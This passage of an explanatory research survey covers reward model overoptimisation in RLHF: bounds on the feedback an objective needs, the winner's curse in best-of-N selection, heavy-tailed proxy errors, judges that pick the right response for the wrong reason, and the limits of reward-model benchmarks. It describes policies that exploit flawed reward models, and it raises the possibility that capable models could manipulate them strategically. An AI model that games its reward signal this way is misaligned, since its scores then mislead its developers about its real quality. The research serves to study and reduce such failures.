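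3. For the agent to be safe half the time, the highest-scoring outcomes of the million groups must be safe half the time on average. Without any information, 1% of them would be.
4. Raising that chance from 1% to 50% in one group takes at least 2.3 bits. Since outcomes are independent, information about one group is useless for the others, and the bits add up. Concentrating on some groups and neglecting others doesn't reduce the total.

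In effect, the objective has to contain a contingency plan for every group, although the agent will use only one of them.

Since a comparison carries at most one bit, 2.3 million bits require at least 2.3 million comparisons. At the earlier figure of 0.16 bits per label, for labelers who are right 73% of the time, the minimum rises to about 15 million. Both numbers are large for human labelers but not absurd, since Chatbot Arena has collected 1.7 million comparisons. Some of the bits can also come from other sources, because a reward model usually starts as a language model already trained on a great deal of writing about what people value.

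Marklund and colleagues suggest much larger totals for the coding agent: specifying a single outcome might take terabytes, and a contingency plan might list millions or billions of outcomes. The attainability factor could well be that large. The terabytes are harder to justify, because the KL factor grows only logarithmically as good outcomes become rarer. With a threshold of 0.5, a baseline of one in a billion gives about 14 bits, and reaching a terabyte would require a baseline of about 1 in 2 to the power of 16 trillion. Describing an outcome in full may take a terabyte, but steering an agent towards any safe outcome would take that much only if safe outcomes were that rare.

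### Which way capability cuts

In this formula, new strategies can lower the required number of bits rather than raise it. Attainability is the highest probability that any policy can achieve, so with the outcomes fixed, an additional policy can raise it but never lower it. If new abilities make the most attainable outcome ten times as likely, from one in a million to one in 100,000, the minimum falls from 2.3 million bits to 233,000.

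This doesn't show that more capable agents are safer. The theorem gives a minimum number of bits, and a lower minimum doesn't guarantee that fewer bits are enough. It also compares the best policy with simple behaviour, not a weaker agent with a stronger one. It assumes throughout that the agent knows its environment and finds the best policy for its objective, and the danger comes from this skill at optimising.

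Other changes that come with capability raise the minimum. If an agent with the wrong objective can do more damage, the baseline falls. A drop from 0.01 to 0.001 raises the KL factor from 2.3 to 4.0 bits, which raises the minimum by about 70%. Wider deployment may have a larger effect. Attainability is an average over environments, and an agent that works in hospitals, warehouses and power stations can attain any particular outcome in a smaller share of them. If that made the most attainable outcome ten times less likely on average, the objective would need ten times as many bits. As in the earlier sections, the loss grows when one choice by the developer, here the objective, has to serve more varied situations.

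### When a little optimisation helps

An objective with far too few bits can still be useful if the agent doesn't pursue it too hard. Marklund and colleagues prove a result they call Goldilocks' Law, in which an agent starts from an even mixture of the best simple policies and incurs a KL penalty for moving away from that mixture. However few bits the designer can supply, some combination of objective and penalty strength makes the agent do better than any simple policy, as long as the policies in the starting mixture sometimes differ in their true value.

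Suppose that two such policies are worth 0.7 and 0.5, and nobody knows which is which. An objective that scores the better one higher 55% of the time gives less than 0.01 bits of information about which is better. Choosing the policy it scores higher 60% of the time, instead of 50%, raises the expected value from 0.600 to 0.602.

The proof uses an objective made of a small multiple of the true reward plus a large amount of independent noise. As the agent begins to optimise, the noise favours good and bad policies equally often, while the small true component always favours good ones. This shows only that some helpful amount of optimisation exists, not how to find it, and the improvement may be tiny. A reward model trained on comparisons may also have errors that don't cancel out. If labelers consistently prefer confident answers, for example, even slight optimisation could favour worse policies.

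The formula of Aouad and colleagues suggests optimising up to a KL budget K of about log(pM). In their model, going further is wasteful rather than harmful, as long as the proxy scores every uncompared response as average. Real proxies sometimes give such responses very high scores, which is how overoptimisation starts. The safe amount of optimisation therefore depends partly on how good unexamined options are. If they are about as good as the usual output, a mistake does little harm, but if most of them are disastrous, a strong optimiser with a poor objective is worse than no optimiser.

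### When one comparison is informative about other options

Because a reward model generalises from similar text, a comparison between two itineraries for Rome can also improve its scores for itineraries for Lisbon. Suppose a proxy's scores correlate at 0.8 with the gold reward, even on responses nobody has compared, and the two are jointly normal. The response with the highest proxy score then achieves about 80% of the best available gain, whether there are a million possible responses or a trillion. In the earlier table, where rewards were independent, the share fell from 98% to 69% as the number of options grew.

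Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, quantify the role of such structure in a simple case where every response is either acceptable or not. The learner is given labelled examples, each with k responses to a prompt. It learns to tell an acceptable response from an unacceptable one, then runs a tournament among k new candidates. Ignoring logarithmic factors, a number of examples proportional to k²d is enough, where d is a quantity they call the alignment dimension. The total number of possible responses does not appear in this bound.

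The alignment dimension, d, is the largest number of response pairs for which every combination of winners is possible before any data arrives. If a prompt has 1,000 unrelated responses, they form 500 separate pairs, and any response in a pair could be the acceptable one, so d is at least 500 and grows with every pair of options added. If the only unknown is how long a response can be before users reject it, the shorter of two responses is never the worse choice, so d is 0 however many lengths there are. Hanneke and colleagues prove that if d is infinite, no method can learn to choose reliably from any finite number of examples.

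The k² matters when good responses are rare. If 10% of a model's responses are acceptable, about 37 candidates are enough to keep the error rate below 5%, given enough examples. If only 1% are acceptable, it takes about 369 candidates, and because of the k², the sufficient number of examples rises roughly a hundredfold. A more capable model that writes acceptable responses more often would therefore need fewer examples. However, this theory treats every response as either acceptable or not, so it leaves out the trade-offs between strong and weak preferences that caused the losses in earlier sections.

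Structure helps only if the comparisons cover the features that matter. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, measure coverage with a quantity they call connectivity. For any two scoring rules that the reward model could learn, connectivity compares how much they differ on the pairs in the dataset with how much they differ on the responses that will be tested. If two rules agree on every compared pair but disagree about new responses, connectivity is zero and more comparisons of the same kind cannot distinguish them, as in the earlier case of a travel assistant that starts to spend its users' money.

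Pukdee and colleagues tested this by training the same kind of reward model on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets, then evaluating all four models on general instructions from one of the datasets, UltraFeedback. Two safety datasets had low connectivity to the test set, and their reward models were 74% and 75% accurate. A third dataset had much higher connectivity, and its model reached 78%, although it separated good from bad responses by smaller margins. The model trained on UltraFeedback's own training data reached 82%. Four datasets is a small sample, and the less connected of the two safety datasets gave slightly higher accuracy than the other, so coverage was clearly not the only influence.

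Collecting comparisons of responses like those the trained model will write should therefore help. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from a bound on how well RLHF generalises, although the bound doesn't show how many comparisons to collect.

Even a reward model that is accurate on average may fail on the rare responses that strong optimisation selects. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove a bound on the resulting loss that doesn't assume independent rewards. Suppose the best response appears once in C of the original model's outputs, and the reward model's typical error (root mean square) on those outputs is ε. In the worst case, any method that selects responses using this reward model falls short of the best response by at least ¼ × ε × √C. With an error of 0.01 on a scale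 from 0 to 1, the loss is at least 0.025 when C is 100, and at least 0.25 when C is 10,000. The loss can be this large because a response that appears once in 10,000 outputs can have a completely wrong score and still contribute only 0.01 to the typical error. The bound rises if new options make the best response a rarer one, and falls if training makes good responses more common.

### Similar outcomes and safe objectives

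Marklund and colleagues also extend their theorem to generalisation. They group similar outcomes into cells, assuming that all outcomes in a cell have the same value and that different cells are independent. The formula is the same, except that attainability is now the chance of reaching at least one outcome in a cell. They argue that this changes little for the coding agent, because similar outcomes should be about equally attainable. In the extreme case, either every outcome in a cell is attainable or none is, so the cell is no easier to reach than a single outcome.

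That assumption has a very large effect. The table compares the extreme case with one in which the outcomes in a cell are attainable independently of one another. Both use the attainability from the earlier case, one in a million for each outcome.

| Outcomes per cell | All attainable or none | Attainable independently |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 million bits | 2.3 million bits |
| 1,000 | 2.3 million bits | 2,300 bits |
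| 1 million | 2.3 million bits | 3.7 bits |

Both patterns are plausible for different features of an outcome. Suppose a million outcomes differ only in the weather that the grid's sensors record. On any given day the agent can attain only the outcomes that match the actual weather, so each one is rarely attainable, but at least one always is. Generalising across them removes nearly all of the burden. But if a group of outcomes all depend on whether a new type of battery works, they succeed or fail together, and generalising across them doesn't make the group any more attainable.

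Researchers also disagree about how far human values generalise. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) argues that these values are messy, depend heavily on context and don't seem to reduce to simple principles. An AI therefore has to infer how people would value outcomes they have never communicated about, and the paper concludes that this becomes harder as the AI becomes more capable. If the paper is right, the cells are small, and new outcomes often fall outside the cells people have judged.

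Shared assumptions can greatly reduce the communication needed, as a result about conversation rather than comparisons illustrates. *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) considers a person and an AI who exchange messages until they roughly agree on how good a task's result will be. If they start with different expectations about the world, the number of messages that Nayebi proves sufficient grows in proportion to the number of possible states of the task. If they start with the same expectations, an earlier theorem by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson gives a sufficient number that doesn't depend on the number of states.

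The amount of feedback needed also depends on when people give it. Marklund and colleagues prove their bound for an objective that the designer fixes before the agent learns about its environment, and they recommend studying agents that keep learning what people want while they work. In the simplified proof, a designer who could wait until the attainable group was known would need to supply about 2.3 bits for that group instead of 2.3 million bits for all the groups. This reduction depends on the agent asking before it acts and on people being able to judge the outcomes it describes.

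## What happens when a learned reward is optimised harder

A reward model can rank most responses correctly and still lead a policy to bad ones. Optimisation selects for high scores, and a response can score highly either because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. Optimising harder finds more of the overrated responses.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) asked a language model "What is full of holes but still holds water?" They had a small reward model pick the answer with the highest proxy reward, and used a larger reward model to give the answers a gold reward. From 10 answers, the small model picked "A sponge". From 100, it picked a muddled answer about tornadoes, which had a higher proxy reward than the sponge (0.90 against 0.23) but a lower gold reward (−0.34 against 0.48). From 30,000, it picked a pothole, with a gold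 reward of 0.55. The larger model evidently makes mistakes too, since it scored the pothole above the sponge.

### Rare errors and the winner's curse

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares best-of-N to an auction, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's worth. Economists call this the winner's curse.

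How much harm the curse does depends on how common very large errors are. Suppose gold rewards follow a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and consider two reward models:

- The light-tailed model adds an independent, normally distributed error of the same spread to every score. Very large errors almost never occur.
- The heavy-tailed model scores 999 responses in 1,000 perfectly and hugely overrates the rest. These errors vary so much in size that gold reward has no influence on which overrated response scores highest.

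| Outputs searched (N) | Light-tailed: winner's proxy reward | Light-tailed: winner's gold reward | Heavy-tailed: winner's gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 0.00 |

When the proxy's error has light tails, error makes up half of the winning response's proxy reward, but the gold reward keeps rising as selection gets stronger. When the error has heavy tails, an overrated response wins whenever the batch contains one, which happens 63% of the time in batches of 1,000. Yet the heavy-tailed model picks the better of two random responses 99.9% of the time, compared with only 75% for the light-tailed model. Accuracy on pairs, a common test of reward models, would therefore rank the heavy-tailed model higher even though it fails under strong selection.

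A KL penalty may not help. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that with heavy-tailed errors, a policy can reach any proxy reward while staying arbitrarily close to the starting policy. For example, if the chance of an error above x is 1/x², one response in a million has an error above 1,000. A policy that writes such responses 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves as before, has a KL divergence of only about 0.08, but its average proxy reward rises by at least 10. Its gold reward hardly changes, because 99% of its outputs are unchanged. If the errors were normal with a standard deviation of 1, the same shift would raise the average proxy reward by only about 0.05.

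Kwa and colleagues show that weakening the penalty raises gold reward without limit if errors are light-tailed and independent of gold reward, and gold reward has no upper limit. They also tested two open reward models and found scores consistent with light tails. For one of them, they searched for token sequences with extreme scores. Producing the highest-scoring one 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of about 13 and raised the average reward by less than 0.03.

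However, Kwa and colleagues doubt that real errors are independent of quality. Gao and colleagues describe how the two could be linked. If longer answers are always better in the training data, a reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. Gold reward can then fall even though no error is enormous.

Khalaf and colleagues distinguish four patterns in average gold reward as N grows: it may rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. Their theorem states that average gold reward changes direction at most once, which would make the best N easy to find, but this requires the extra condition that gold reward itself changes direction at most once as the proxy score rises. Suppose a response with proxy rank x, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest, has gold reward x − x¹⁰ + x¹⁰⁰. The average gold reward is then 0.55 for best-of-3,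 0.45 for best-of-30 and 0.58 for best-of-100, so a developer who stopped at the first peak would miss the higher values at larger N.

### The curves of Gao and colleagues

Measuring overoptimisation with human judges is expensive because every stage of training needs many new judgments. Gao and colleagues replaced the judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from OpenAI's earlier work. This model supplied the gold reward and labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as better. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using best-of-N and reinforcement learning.

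Gold reward first rose and then fell. With the starting policy's gold reward set to zero, two formulas fitted the curves well:

best-of-N: gold reward = √KL × (a − b√KL)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = √KL × (a − b log √KL)

The coefficient a describes how fast gold reward rises at first, and b describes how strongly further optimisation erodes the gain. Their values differ between best-of-N and reinforcement learning. In best-of-N, gold reward peaks at √KL = a/(2b), and the gain falls to zero at four times the peak's KL divergence. In reinforcement learning, the gain falls to zero at about 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to N = 60,000.

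Larger proxies had a lower *b*. If gold reward under best-of-N peaked at a KL divergence of 4 (an N of about 150), halving *b* without changing *a* would double the height of the peak and move it to a KL divergence of 16 (an N of about 24 million). In reinforcement learning, *a* was nearly the same for all proxy sizes, so a larger proxy mainly delayed the decline. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) also found that reward models with 160 million parameters did consistently better than ones with 70 million over several rounds of training.

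More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than chance, and larger proxies didn't pass the threshold with many fewer comparisons. Training on four times as many distinct comparisons helped a great deal, but training on the same comparisons four times instead of once gave no improvement.

Gao and colleagues attribute the erosion term mainly to responses unlike those the proxy was trained on. Independent normal errors can't explain the erosion, because with such errors gold reward would keep rising with the proxy, as in the light-tailed column above.

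Their results also show the limits of KL divergence as a measure of optimisation. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-N to reach the same proxy reward, so the same KL divergence can mean different amounts of optimisation. Adding a KL penalty did not improve the gold reward at any given KL divergence, so the penalty worked like stopping training early.

### Methods without a separate reward model

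DPO has no separate proxy to exploit, but it shows the same rise and fall. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two variants, IPO and SLiC, each with seven strengths of KL penalty. GPT-4's judgments of the summaries served as the gold standard.

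With weak penalties, the models often did best after training on a quarter of the data and then got worse. The reinforcement-learning formula above fitted these curves too, although a quadratic in √KL fitted about as well. Among models of the same size, accuracy in ranking the training comparisons was only weakly related to summary quality.

The smallest model overoptimised most. It moved furthest from its starting point and began to decline almost immediately, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. Smaller models' probabilities also tracked summary length more closely, which suggests that they had learned a simple feature instead of quality. But in DPO the policy is also the reward model, so a larger policy comes with a better reward model, and these results can't show what happens when only the policy improves.

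### When more search does harm

For best-of-N, Huang and colleagues derive the rise and fall without assuming a shape for the errors. Leaving out constants and logarithms, and with rewards between 0 and 1, they bound the shortfall from a good target policy by

C/N + ε√N

C is larger when the original model rarely writes the target's responses, and ε is again the reward model's typical error. With C = 100 and ε = 0.001, the sum is 0.13 at N = 1,000, falls to about 0.09 at N = 3,000, then rises to 0.32 at N = 100,000.

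The second part comes from rare responses that can be badly misscored even when the typical error is small. With ε = 0.001, one response in 100,000 could be overrated by 0.32, and a search through 100,000 responses has a 63% chance of finding at least one such response. Huang and colleagues prove that the loss can grow at this rate, up to logarithmic factors.

They also show that a different selection method avoids the decline. It chooses each response with a probability proportional to how far its score exceeds a threshold, so one response with an extreme score cannot receive all the probability. Its guarantee does not get worse as N grows. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the responses chosen by best-of-8,192 with a weak reward model were 5.6% less accurate than the ordinary outputs of Phi-3-Mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model. Those chosen by the alternative were 0.9% more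 accurate, a difference within the margin of error. With two better reward models, best-of-N did about as well as the alternative or slightly better.

Other selection methods have had mixed results. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) lowers the scores of atypical responses, and reports that quality kept improving as N grew, whereas under standard best-of-N it rose and then fell. In models that control robots, *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found that increasing N favoured actions with overoptimistic scores. Choosing randomly among 75 candidates, with higher-scoring ones more likely to be picked, helped only modestly.

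### Does a larger policy overoptimise more?

A larger model, a larger KL distance and a larger repertoire are easy to confuse. A larger repertoire changes what training can reach within a given KL distance. Suppose a small model writes a type of overrated response once in a million outputs, and a larger model writes it once in a thousand. Training the small model to produce it every time requires a KL distance of at least 13.8, compared with 6.9 for the larger model. If model size had this effect, larger models would overoptimise at a smaller KL distance.

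In a brief test, Gao and colleagues optimised policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same 12-million-parameter proxy. The larger policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less from optimisation. But gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both policies, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was also nearly equal. A comparison using a 3-billion-parameter proxy gave similar results.

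This is the cleanest test because the proxy stayed fixed and the policies can be compared at equal KL divergence. The larger policy showed no sign of exploiting the reward model more. However, the test covered only two policy sizes, and the larger policy was no bigger than the gold model. Gao and colleagues add that none of their models was capable enough to manipulate a reward model strategically, and that their curves may not hold for models that are.

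Huang and colleagues also varied the policy, with N fixed at 8,192. The table gives the change in GSM8K accuracy relative to each policy's ordinary outputs.

| Policy | With a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model | With an 8-billion-parameter reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini (3.8 billion) | −5.6% | +13.1% |
| Phi-3-Small (7 billion) | −3.1% | +5.9% |
| Llama-3-3B | −4.4% | +30.5% |
| Mistral-7B | −12.1% | +63.7% |

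The reward model clearly mattered more than the policy's size. Every policy lost accuracy with the weak reward model and gained accuracy with the strong one. With the weak reward model, the larger Phi-3 model lost less than the smaller one here but did worse on the harder MATH problems. These two differences are in opposite directions, and each is about one and a half times its margin of error, so they show no clear effect of size.

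*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (October 2026) points the other way under one condition. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov trained policies of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters to write stories. In each round, a policy wrote two new stories for a prompt, a 4-billion-parameter judge picked one, and DPO updated the policy. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit votes supplied the gold ratings.

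Larger policies did better when the judge gave its verdict directly, but peaked earlier when the judge reasoned first. With the reasoning judge, the two smallest policies peaked near the end of training, which lasted about 460 steps, while the 4-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 320 and the 8-billion-parameter policy around step 130. In one run of the 4-billion-parameter policy, the judge's rating rose from 1,808 to 1,972 between steps 320 and 460, while the gold rating fell from 803 to 501.

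The earlier peak is consistent with the result of Gao and colleagues, who compared policies at equal KL divergence, not after equal numbers of steps. The 8-billion-parameter policy may have moved further from its starting point in its first 130 steps than the smaller ones did. It also had the highest peak of the four, so a developer who stopped each run at its peak would still have preferred it. Each setting had only one training run.

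The gold ratings in this experiment are also somewhat suspect. At the peak of one run with the direct judge, 94% of the stories by a 4-billion-parameter policy shared the same opening line. The gold model rated the direct judge's policies clearly higher than the reasoning judge's, but another learned judge preferred them in only 42 of 80 comparisons. Some of the measured improvement may therefore come from overoptimising the gold model itself.

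Training can also take a policy beyond what its reward model can judge well, without making the policy larger. In *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, Cieślak and Łubiński (2026) used a fixed selector to choose the best of 16 answers to each GSM8K problem, before and after training the policy. An answer counted as a success only if it was correct and in the required format.

| | Before training | After training |
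|---|---|---|
| Success rate of a single answer | 30% | 65% |
| At least one success among 16 | 87% | 93% |
| Success rate of the selected answer | 73% | 67% |
| Share of the possible gain captured | 76% | 9% |

Before training, only 42% of answers had the right format, so a selector could help a lot by rejecting the others. After training, 98% had the right format, and most of the remaining failures were wrong answers that a format check can't detect. The trained policy was better on its own, but selection added almost nothing, and the selected answers were slightly worse than those selected before training.

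None of these language-model experiments measured the range of behaviours available to the policy. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) comes closer, using simulated agents. In a traffic-control task, allowing more precise actions left the proxy reward roughly constant while the true reward fell. Options that score equally on the proxy can differ in true value, and optimising the proxy does not favour the better ones. Larger models also earned more proxy reward and less true reward.

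### Does the loss come from using comparisons?

| Experiment | Policy size | Amount of optimisation | Set of strategies | Proxy learned from comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, main curves | Fixed | Varied | Not varied deliberately | Yes, noiseless |
| Gao and colleagues, policy test | Varied | Compared at equal KL | Not measured | Yes, noiseless |
| Rafailov and colleagues | Varied, together with the implicit reward | Varied | Not measured | Yes, human |
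| Huang and colleagues, policy tables | Varied | Fixed N | Not measured | Mostly |
| Raychev and colleagues | Varied | Equal steps, KL not matched | Not measured | Yes, from a gold model |
| Cieślak and Łubiński | Fixed | Before and after training | Not measured | No |
| *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* | Varied | Varied by training steps | Varied by precision of actions | No |

The traffic experiment used hand-written proxy rewards, so its loss can't come from missing information about preference strength. For the main curves in Gao and colleagues' paper, one consistent scorer produced every label. A complete ranking of the responses to each prompt would have been enough for best-of-N to find the best one. The proxies failed because they generalised imperfectly from a limited number of comparisons.

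Not recording how much better one answer is than another could still affect which errors a proxy learns, because a reward model has to score answers to many prompts. Suppose that cutting a sentence from an answer improves it by 0.1 for 70% of prompts and makes it worse by 0.5 for the other 30%, and that the reward model can't distinguish the two groups. The shorter answer wins 70% of noiseless comparisons, so the proxy rewards brevity, even though each cut lowers gold reward by 0.08 on average. A proxy fitted to the gold scores would reward the extra detail.

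In this example, gold reward falls from the first step of optimisation. In Gao and colleagues' experiments it rises before it falls, which suggests that errors of this kind did not dominate there. Such errors may still have contributed to the decline, since a real reward model combines many features and could be right about some and wrong about others. One could measure how much of the decline comes from using comparisons by training a second proxy of the same size on the gold scores, with the same prompts and responses. None of the experiments in the table did this.

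## Whether larger reward models and more data close the gap

Developers usually update the reward model as the policy improves. They can build a new one from a stronger language model and train it on more comparisons. Both steps should help because reward models often fail by generalising badly, and Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models delayed the fall in gold reward. But neither step supplies information about the true objective that is missing from all the comparisons.

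In the earlier example, cutting a sentence slightly improves 70% of answers and makes the other 30% much worse. If the 30% are answers to a recognisable kind of prompt, such as requests for safety instructions, a larger reward model can learn to reward detail there and brevity elsewhere. If they go to people who send the same prompts as everyone else, no reward model can tell the cases apart. More noiseless labels would only confirm that the shorter answer wins 70% of the time. The labels would be the same if the cut barely harmed the minority, in which case cutting would be right.

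### Fifteen million forum comparisons

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, trained reward models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on about 15 million comparisons. Each comparison paired two answers to the same question on StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer forums, and the label favoured the answer with more net votes. They then measured how well the models predicted the labels in 12 test sets of three types:

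- Adversarial tests contain responses that look good but have a flaw, such as an inserted factual error. Prediction error fell steadily with more data at every model size.
- Objective tests have known correct answers. The smallest model improved on none of them. The 7-billion-parameter model improved slightly on two and got worse on some harder ones, while the largest improved on all of them.
- Subjective tests contain the preferences of chat users, trained annotators or GPT-4. More data did not help at any size, and sometimes it made the predictions worse.

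Style partly explains the subjective result. As training went on, the models' scores depended less on length and formatting, but some test labels favour longer answers. After Wang and colleagues adjusted for style, the largest model beat the 7-billion-parameter one except on GPT-4's labels. More forum data still brought no improvement.

They also started ordinary reward-model training from the forum-trained models, using about 800,000 other comparisons. The table gives the resulting accuracy, adjusted for style.

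| Test | 7 billion, no forum data | 7 billion, with forum data | 72 billion, no forum data | 72 billion, with forum data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat users' votes | 66.2% | 66.8% | 68.1% | 68.9% |
| Knowledge questions | 68.0% | 70.3% | 79.0% | 79.3% |
| Code | 65.4% | 67.8% | 72.2% | 73.5% |
| Mathematics | 76.6% | 80.4% | 87.8% | 86.2% |

A reward model with ten times as many parameters scored 11 points higher on knowledge questions but only 2 points higher on predicting chat users' votes. The 2-point gain may understate the improvement, because disagreement between voters limits how high accuracy can go. If 70% of people prefer one response, a reward model that always picks that response will match a random voter's choice only 70% of the time. Nobody knows how close the 68.9% accuracy on votes is to that limit.

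Small gains in a reward model's accuracy can also accompany larger gains in the policy's performance. When Wang and colleagues used a reward model trained on forum data in Alibaba's training process, the policy's scores rose from 73.5 to 78.1 on an internal creative-writing test and from 56.6 to 64.5 on a coding test. They still conclude that, for subjective judgments, better annotation matters more than additional data.

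### Judges that reason first

A reward model can also use more computation for each judgment. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) describes a judge that reads a request and two responses, writes out an analysis of points such as accuracy and level of detail, and then picks the better response. On tests of chat, mathematics, code and safety, *RM-R1* (2025) reports average accuracies of 72.4%, 81.5% and 83.9% for reasoning judges with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, compared with 69.5% for a conventional reward model with 340 billion. However, the reasoning takes a lot of computation, and *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) notes that it can lead to overthinking. The model in that paper combines quick and slow judgments.

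A more accurate judge does not always train a better policy. In the story-writing experiment by Raychev and colleagues, reasoning judges agreed with the gold labels more often than direct judges at all five sizes tested, yet direct judges produced policies with a higher peak gold rating in seven of eight matched comparisons. One reasoning judge also produced a better policy partway through its training, when it was 79.2% accurate, than it did later, at 82.3%. However, the two kinds of judge were trained by different methods, and the gold model gave direct verdicts, which may have favoured the direct judges.

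One explanation for such reversals, given in *R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026), is that a judge can pick the right response for the wrong reason. In the paper's example, someone describes freezing during a presentation. The judge correctly prefers the sympathetic reply, but does so because it has bullet points. A policy trained with this judge may learn to write bullet points instead of showing sympathy.

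The same 8-billion-parameter policy was trained with two judges of almost equal accuracy, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B. The policy kept improving with Qwen3-14B and got much worse with RRM-32B, although the reward rose steadily in both cases. The table shows how often each judge was right on HelpSteer3 and how many of its correct verdicts were based on a wrong reason.

| Judge | Correct verdicts | Wrong reason, as a share of correct verdicts |
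|---|---|---|
| RRM-32B | 74.7% | 59.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1% | 40.0% |
| Qwen3-14B, trained further on verdicts alone | 75.5% | 46.9% |
| Qwen3-14B, trained further on verdicts and reasons | 76.3% | 29.2% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 76.0% | 11.7% |

Training on verdicts alone made the judge slightly more accurate but its reasons worse. A label that names only the winner rewards equally every reason that leads to that verdict. More capable judges tended to give better reasons, which is encouraging for scaling, and training on reasons also helped. But the policy comparison involved only two judges, which differed in other ways. Gemini 3 Pro also wrote the reference reasons and decided whether each judge's reasons matched them, so the percentages depend on its judgment of what matters.

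### What benchmark accuracy leaves out

A reward model's accuracy is usually the share of held-out pairs in which it gives the higher score to the response labelled as better. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses a harder test, in which reward models must pick the one good response out of four, so guessing succeeds only 25% of the time. The best model tested averaged 84.1% overall but scored 66.3% on prompts with precise constraints, such as avoiding the letter "u".

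One part of the benchmark also measures the distances between scores. "Name a colour of the rainbow" has seven correct answers, so a good reward model should score them all about equally and well above any wrong answer. Full credit requires the gap between right and wrong answers to exceed the spread among the right ones. An ordinary accuracy test would not penalise a reward model that strongly prefers "red" to "green" while ranking both above "brown".

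The benchmark predicts best-of-N results well but is less reliable for reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 responses from one 8-billion-parameter model, and found a correlation of 0.87 between benchmark scores and the quality of the chosen responses. They then used 17 reward models for reinforcement learning. Those that came from the same family as the policy and had trained on similar prompts produced about equally good policies, even though their benchmark scores ranged from 49.8% to 68.5%. Without that match, even top-scoring reward models often failed to improve the policy. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to copy a good reward model's recipe rather than use the model itself.

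Other work also finds a loose link between a reward model's benchmark score and the quality of the policy trained with it. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among the best models on the original RewardBench, benchmark score correlated negatively with results after RLHF. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) found that higher benchmark scores did not necessarily lead to better policies, although reward-model size clearly mattered. A policy trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model raised its reward by writing longer answers. With a 72-billion-parameter reward model, answer length stayed much more stable, and the policy did better on both chat and mathematics.

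One reason for the weak link is that the test pairs often come from models other than the one being trained. The reward model's task can also get harder as the policy improves. Suppose the reward model's errors are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.1 for each response. It correctly orders two responses 0.3 apart in value 98% of the time, but two responses 0.05 apart only 64% of the time. If a better policy writes mostly good responses that differ little, accuracy on its outputs falls even though the reward model hasn't changed. Each mistake also loses less value, so the lower accuracy need not mean a larger overall loss of value.

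### Why the spread of scores matters

Two reward models can rank every response identically and still train a policy at very different speeds. Suppose a policy writes three responses equally often. One reward model scores them 0, 0.5 and 1. The other scores them 0.49, 0.50 and 0.51, and gives its highest and lowest scores to responses the policy almost never writes. Both have perfect accuracy, but the policy learns much more slowly from the second because the scores for its usual responses barely differ.

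In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) measure this spread by the variance of the scores over the policy's own outputs. They prove that a given improvement takes time at least of order 1 divided by the cube root of the variance. In the example, the variances are 0.167 and 0.000067, so this minimum time is about 14 times as long for the second reward model. A perfectly accurate reward model can therefore train a policy more slowly than a much less accurate one.

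To test this, they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy with reward models that had learned from different mixtures of responses, all adjusted to the same overall scale. They also compressed the gold model's scores while keeping their order.

| Source of rewards | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's outputs | Accuracy on responses from a public dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's outputs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
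| Trained on an even mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on the public dataset | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold model | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold model, compressed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

Gold reward rose much more slowly under the compressed gold model than under less accurate reward models. For the first couple of passes through the data, one of the proxies did better than the gold model itself. But with longer training, gold reward levelled off sooner under the proxies and sometimes fell. A large spread in rewards speeds up training, but accuracy still affects how much gold reward the policy eventually achieves.

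The first and third rows also show that a general benchmark can be misleading. The reward model that did best on the public dataset was barely better than chance on the policy's own outputs.

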